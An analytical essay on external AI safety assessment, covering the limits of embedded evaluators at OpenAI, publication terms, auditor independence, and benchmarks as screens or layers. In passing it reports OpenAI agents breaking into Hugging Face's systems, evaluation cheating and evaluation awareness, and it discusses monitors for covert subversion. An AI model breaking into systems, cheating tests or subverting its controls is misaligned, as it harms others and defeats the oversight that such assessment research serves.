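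Judging whether a company's safeguards work takes far more than a model's scores. Desai points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to make that judgement, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both comply even if their assessments differed greatly in rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and would benefit from rules that required accreditation, but anyone can confirm that the definitions are missing by reading the accord.

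### How much outside assessors can see

Assessing safeguards requires access to the company as well as the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, misses too much. Some of the worst risks may arise while staff are using a model inside the company. Others depend on procedures, such as whether monitors cover every place the model runs. Evaluation awareness also weakens final tests. Apollo thinks final tests could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face's systems in July, because it arose much earlier in development.

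In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods, and only approved staff |
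| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the monitors that watch for it | One training run at first, in less depth than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers approved in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

The four claims that Apollo will test, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), are a good example of an assurance argument for a leading model. The claims are that training gave models no incentive to subvert their controls, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Only the claim about strong tests resembles a benchmark. The claim about internal use depends on the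 one about detection, because finding no attempts in the logs is reassuring only if the logs would have shown them.

Critics mainly object to how little the assessors can see. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before the company fired him, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to "quietly walk back". Both comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams.

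OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. The company told Boise State Public Radio that it has a process for confirming things assessors learn informally. OpenAI says in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that the access will let assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

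The restrictions do the most harm to that last aim. An assessor mainly needs the models, the data and enough computing power to test a claim that both sides have already written down, such as whether a set of tests provokes subversion. But to find a failure that nobody has listed, she needs to hear what worries the staff, and a list of approved contacts makes that harder. The November terms therefore look adequate for testing much of Apollo's second claim but weak for finding unexpected failures.

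The publishing terms are better than the access terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its six researchers, who will work inside OpenAI for four months, may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, and they can report a refusal to confirm. Readers will know that something is missing, but not whether it would have made the company look better or worse.

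Outside testers already work under tighter conditions than readers may assume. METR states in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that it signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR still published its finding that cheating made its measurement unreliable. OpenAI evidently did not block that awkward result, but outsiders cannot tell what the report would have contained without the approval requirement.

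Independence is a separate problem from access. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and notes a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, which Goodfire turned down. Goodfire's research may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an assessment that mainly serves the company it assesses can't serve as an audit, whatever the assessor's motives.

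### When access doesn't produce evidence

Wider access would still not settle the matter. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, asks how to make sure the results are useful now that companies have promised to let evaluators in. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why the question matters, because three outside researchers had only six days on site, spread over three visits, and more material than they could read.

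The three reviewers had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have significantly worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. If each person could read 100 runs a day, the three would read 1,800 in six days, less than 0.2% of a million, and would have access to the rest but no evidence about them.

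Evidence also has to influence decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in development decisions. Apollo proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify each one. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it does such work, but the design would make it easier for outsiders to see which claims nobody had tested.

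Other proposals would change who chooses the assessor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, fund them through fees from developers who opt in, and assign one to each audit. An auditor who depends on a developer for the next contract has a reason to soften bad news, and assignment by a neutral body removes most of that pressure. The memo overstates the present problem in claiming that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by developers or firms they select, because government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models.

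The plan's weakness is that joining would be optional, so the developers who most need scrutiny could stay out. Accreditation also requires agreement on what counts as a competent assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds little agreement about the key risks, and calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. A standards body might help produce some of that agreement. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one for early 2027, but they would then be helping to write the standards for their own assessments.

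### A screen, a layer or a false comfort

Evaluators disagree more about how to use benchmarks than about whether they are useful. One use is as a cheap first screen before trials. Suppose a retailer is choosing among refund agents from ten vendors, and a trial of each costs £20,000. Trialling all ten would cost £200,000. Testing every agent on the same 600 customers and trialling only the best three would cost £60,000 plus the cost of the test. The worst likely mistake is rejecting a good agent because it mishandled a date format, which the retailer can accept.

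Screening for danger with a benchmark is risky because underestimating a model's abilities can let a dangerous model through. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models have a dangerous ability, and a regulator fully investigates only models that score above a threshold on a benchmark. If weak elicitation makes the benchmark miss 30% of the dangerous models, three will go on sale without a full investigation. A regulator can reduce this risk by setting the threshold low and investigating some models that fall below it, though this takes more work.

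The case for treating a benchmark as one layer among several has better evidence behind it. In a pilot published in November 2025, NIST (2025) tested three applications in three ways. Testers used a fixed set of prompts, then people tried to break each application, and then ordinary users tried it in realistic settings. The scores run from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk:

| Application | Fixed prompts | People trying to break it | Ordinary users |
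|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide that must avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The fixed prompts, the closest of the three methods to a benchmark, gave the travel planner a risk score about a quarter of the one from the hostile testers. For the meal planner, they gave the highest score of the three methods. NIST says comparisons between applications aren't meaningful, and each application faced only three to eight fixed prompts, with people marking the answers. Still, no method could replace the others. NIST's overall risk score for each application matches the highest of its three results, which is more cautious than averaging them.

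OpenAI takes a similar approach to protecting its own systems. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers, including sealed test environments, monitoring, and a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then by customers. OpenAI relies more on containment early on, when it knows less about the model's behaviour. Layers add protection only if they fail for different reasons. A model that recognises tests could do well in both a benchmark and a staged attack, so the second result would add little assurance.

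*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) argues that a badly designed assessment system could miss the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much. This is weak evidence about benchmarks because it concerns a single hiring law, but benchmarks can create false confidence in the same way, since a pass on a narrow test can look like official support for a much wider claim.

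The layered view fits the evidence best of the three, and it allows quick screening where a wrong rejection does little harm. The danger of false confidence in a benchmark score depends on what else supports the assurance argument. The refund manager can check this by leaving the score out of her argument. If the payment limit, the parcel check and the staff takeover would still keep losses to a level the retailer can bear, a misleading score would lose her some money and lead to a dispute with the vendor. If nothing else in her argument would stop the losses, she is relying on the benchmark to support claims that it never tested.
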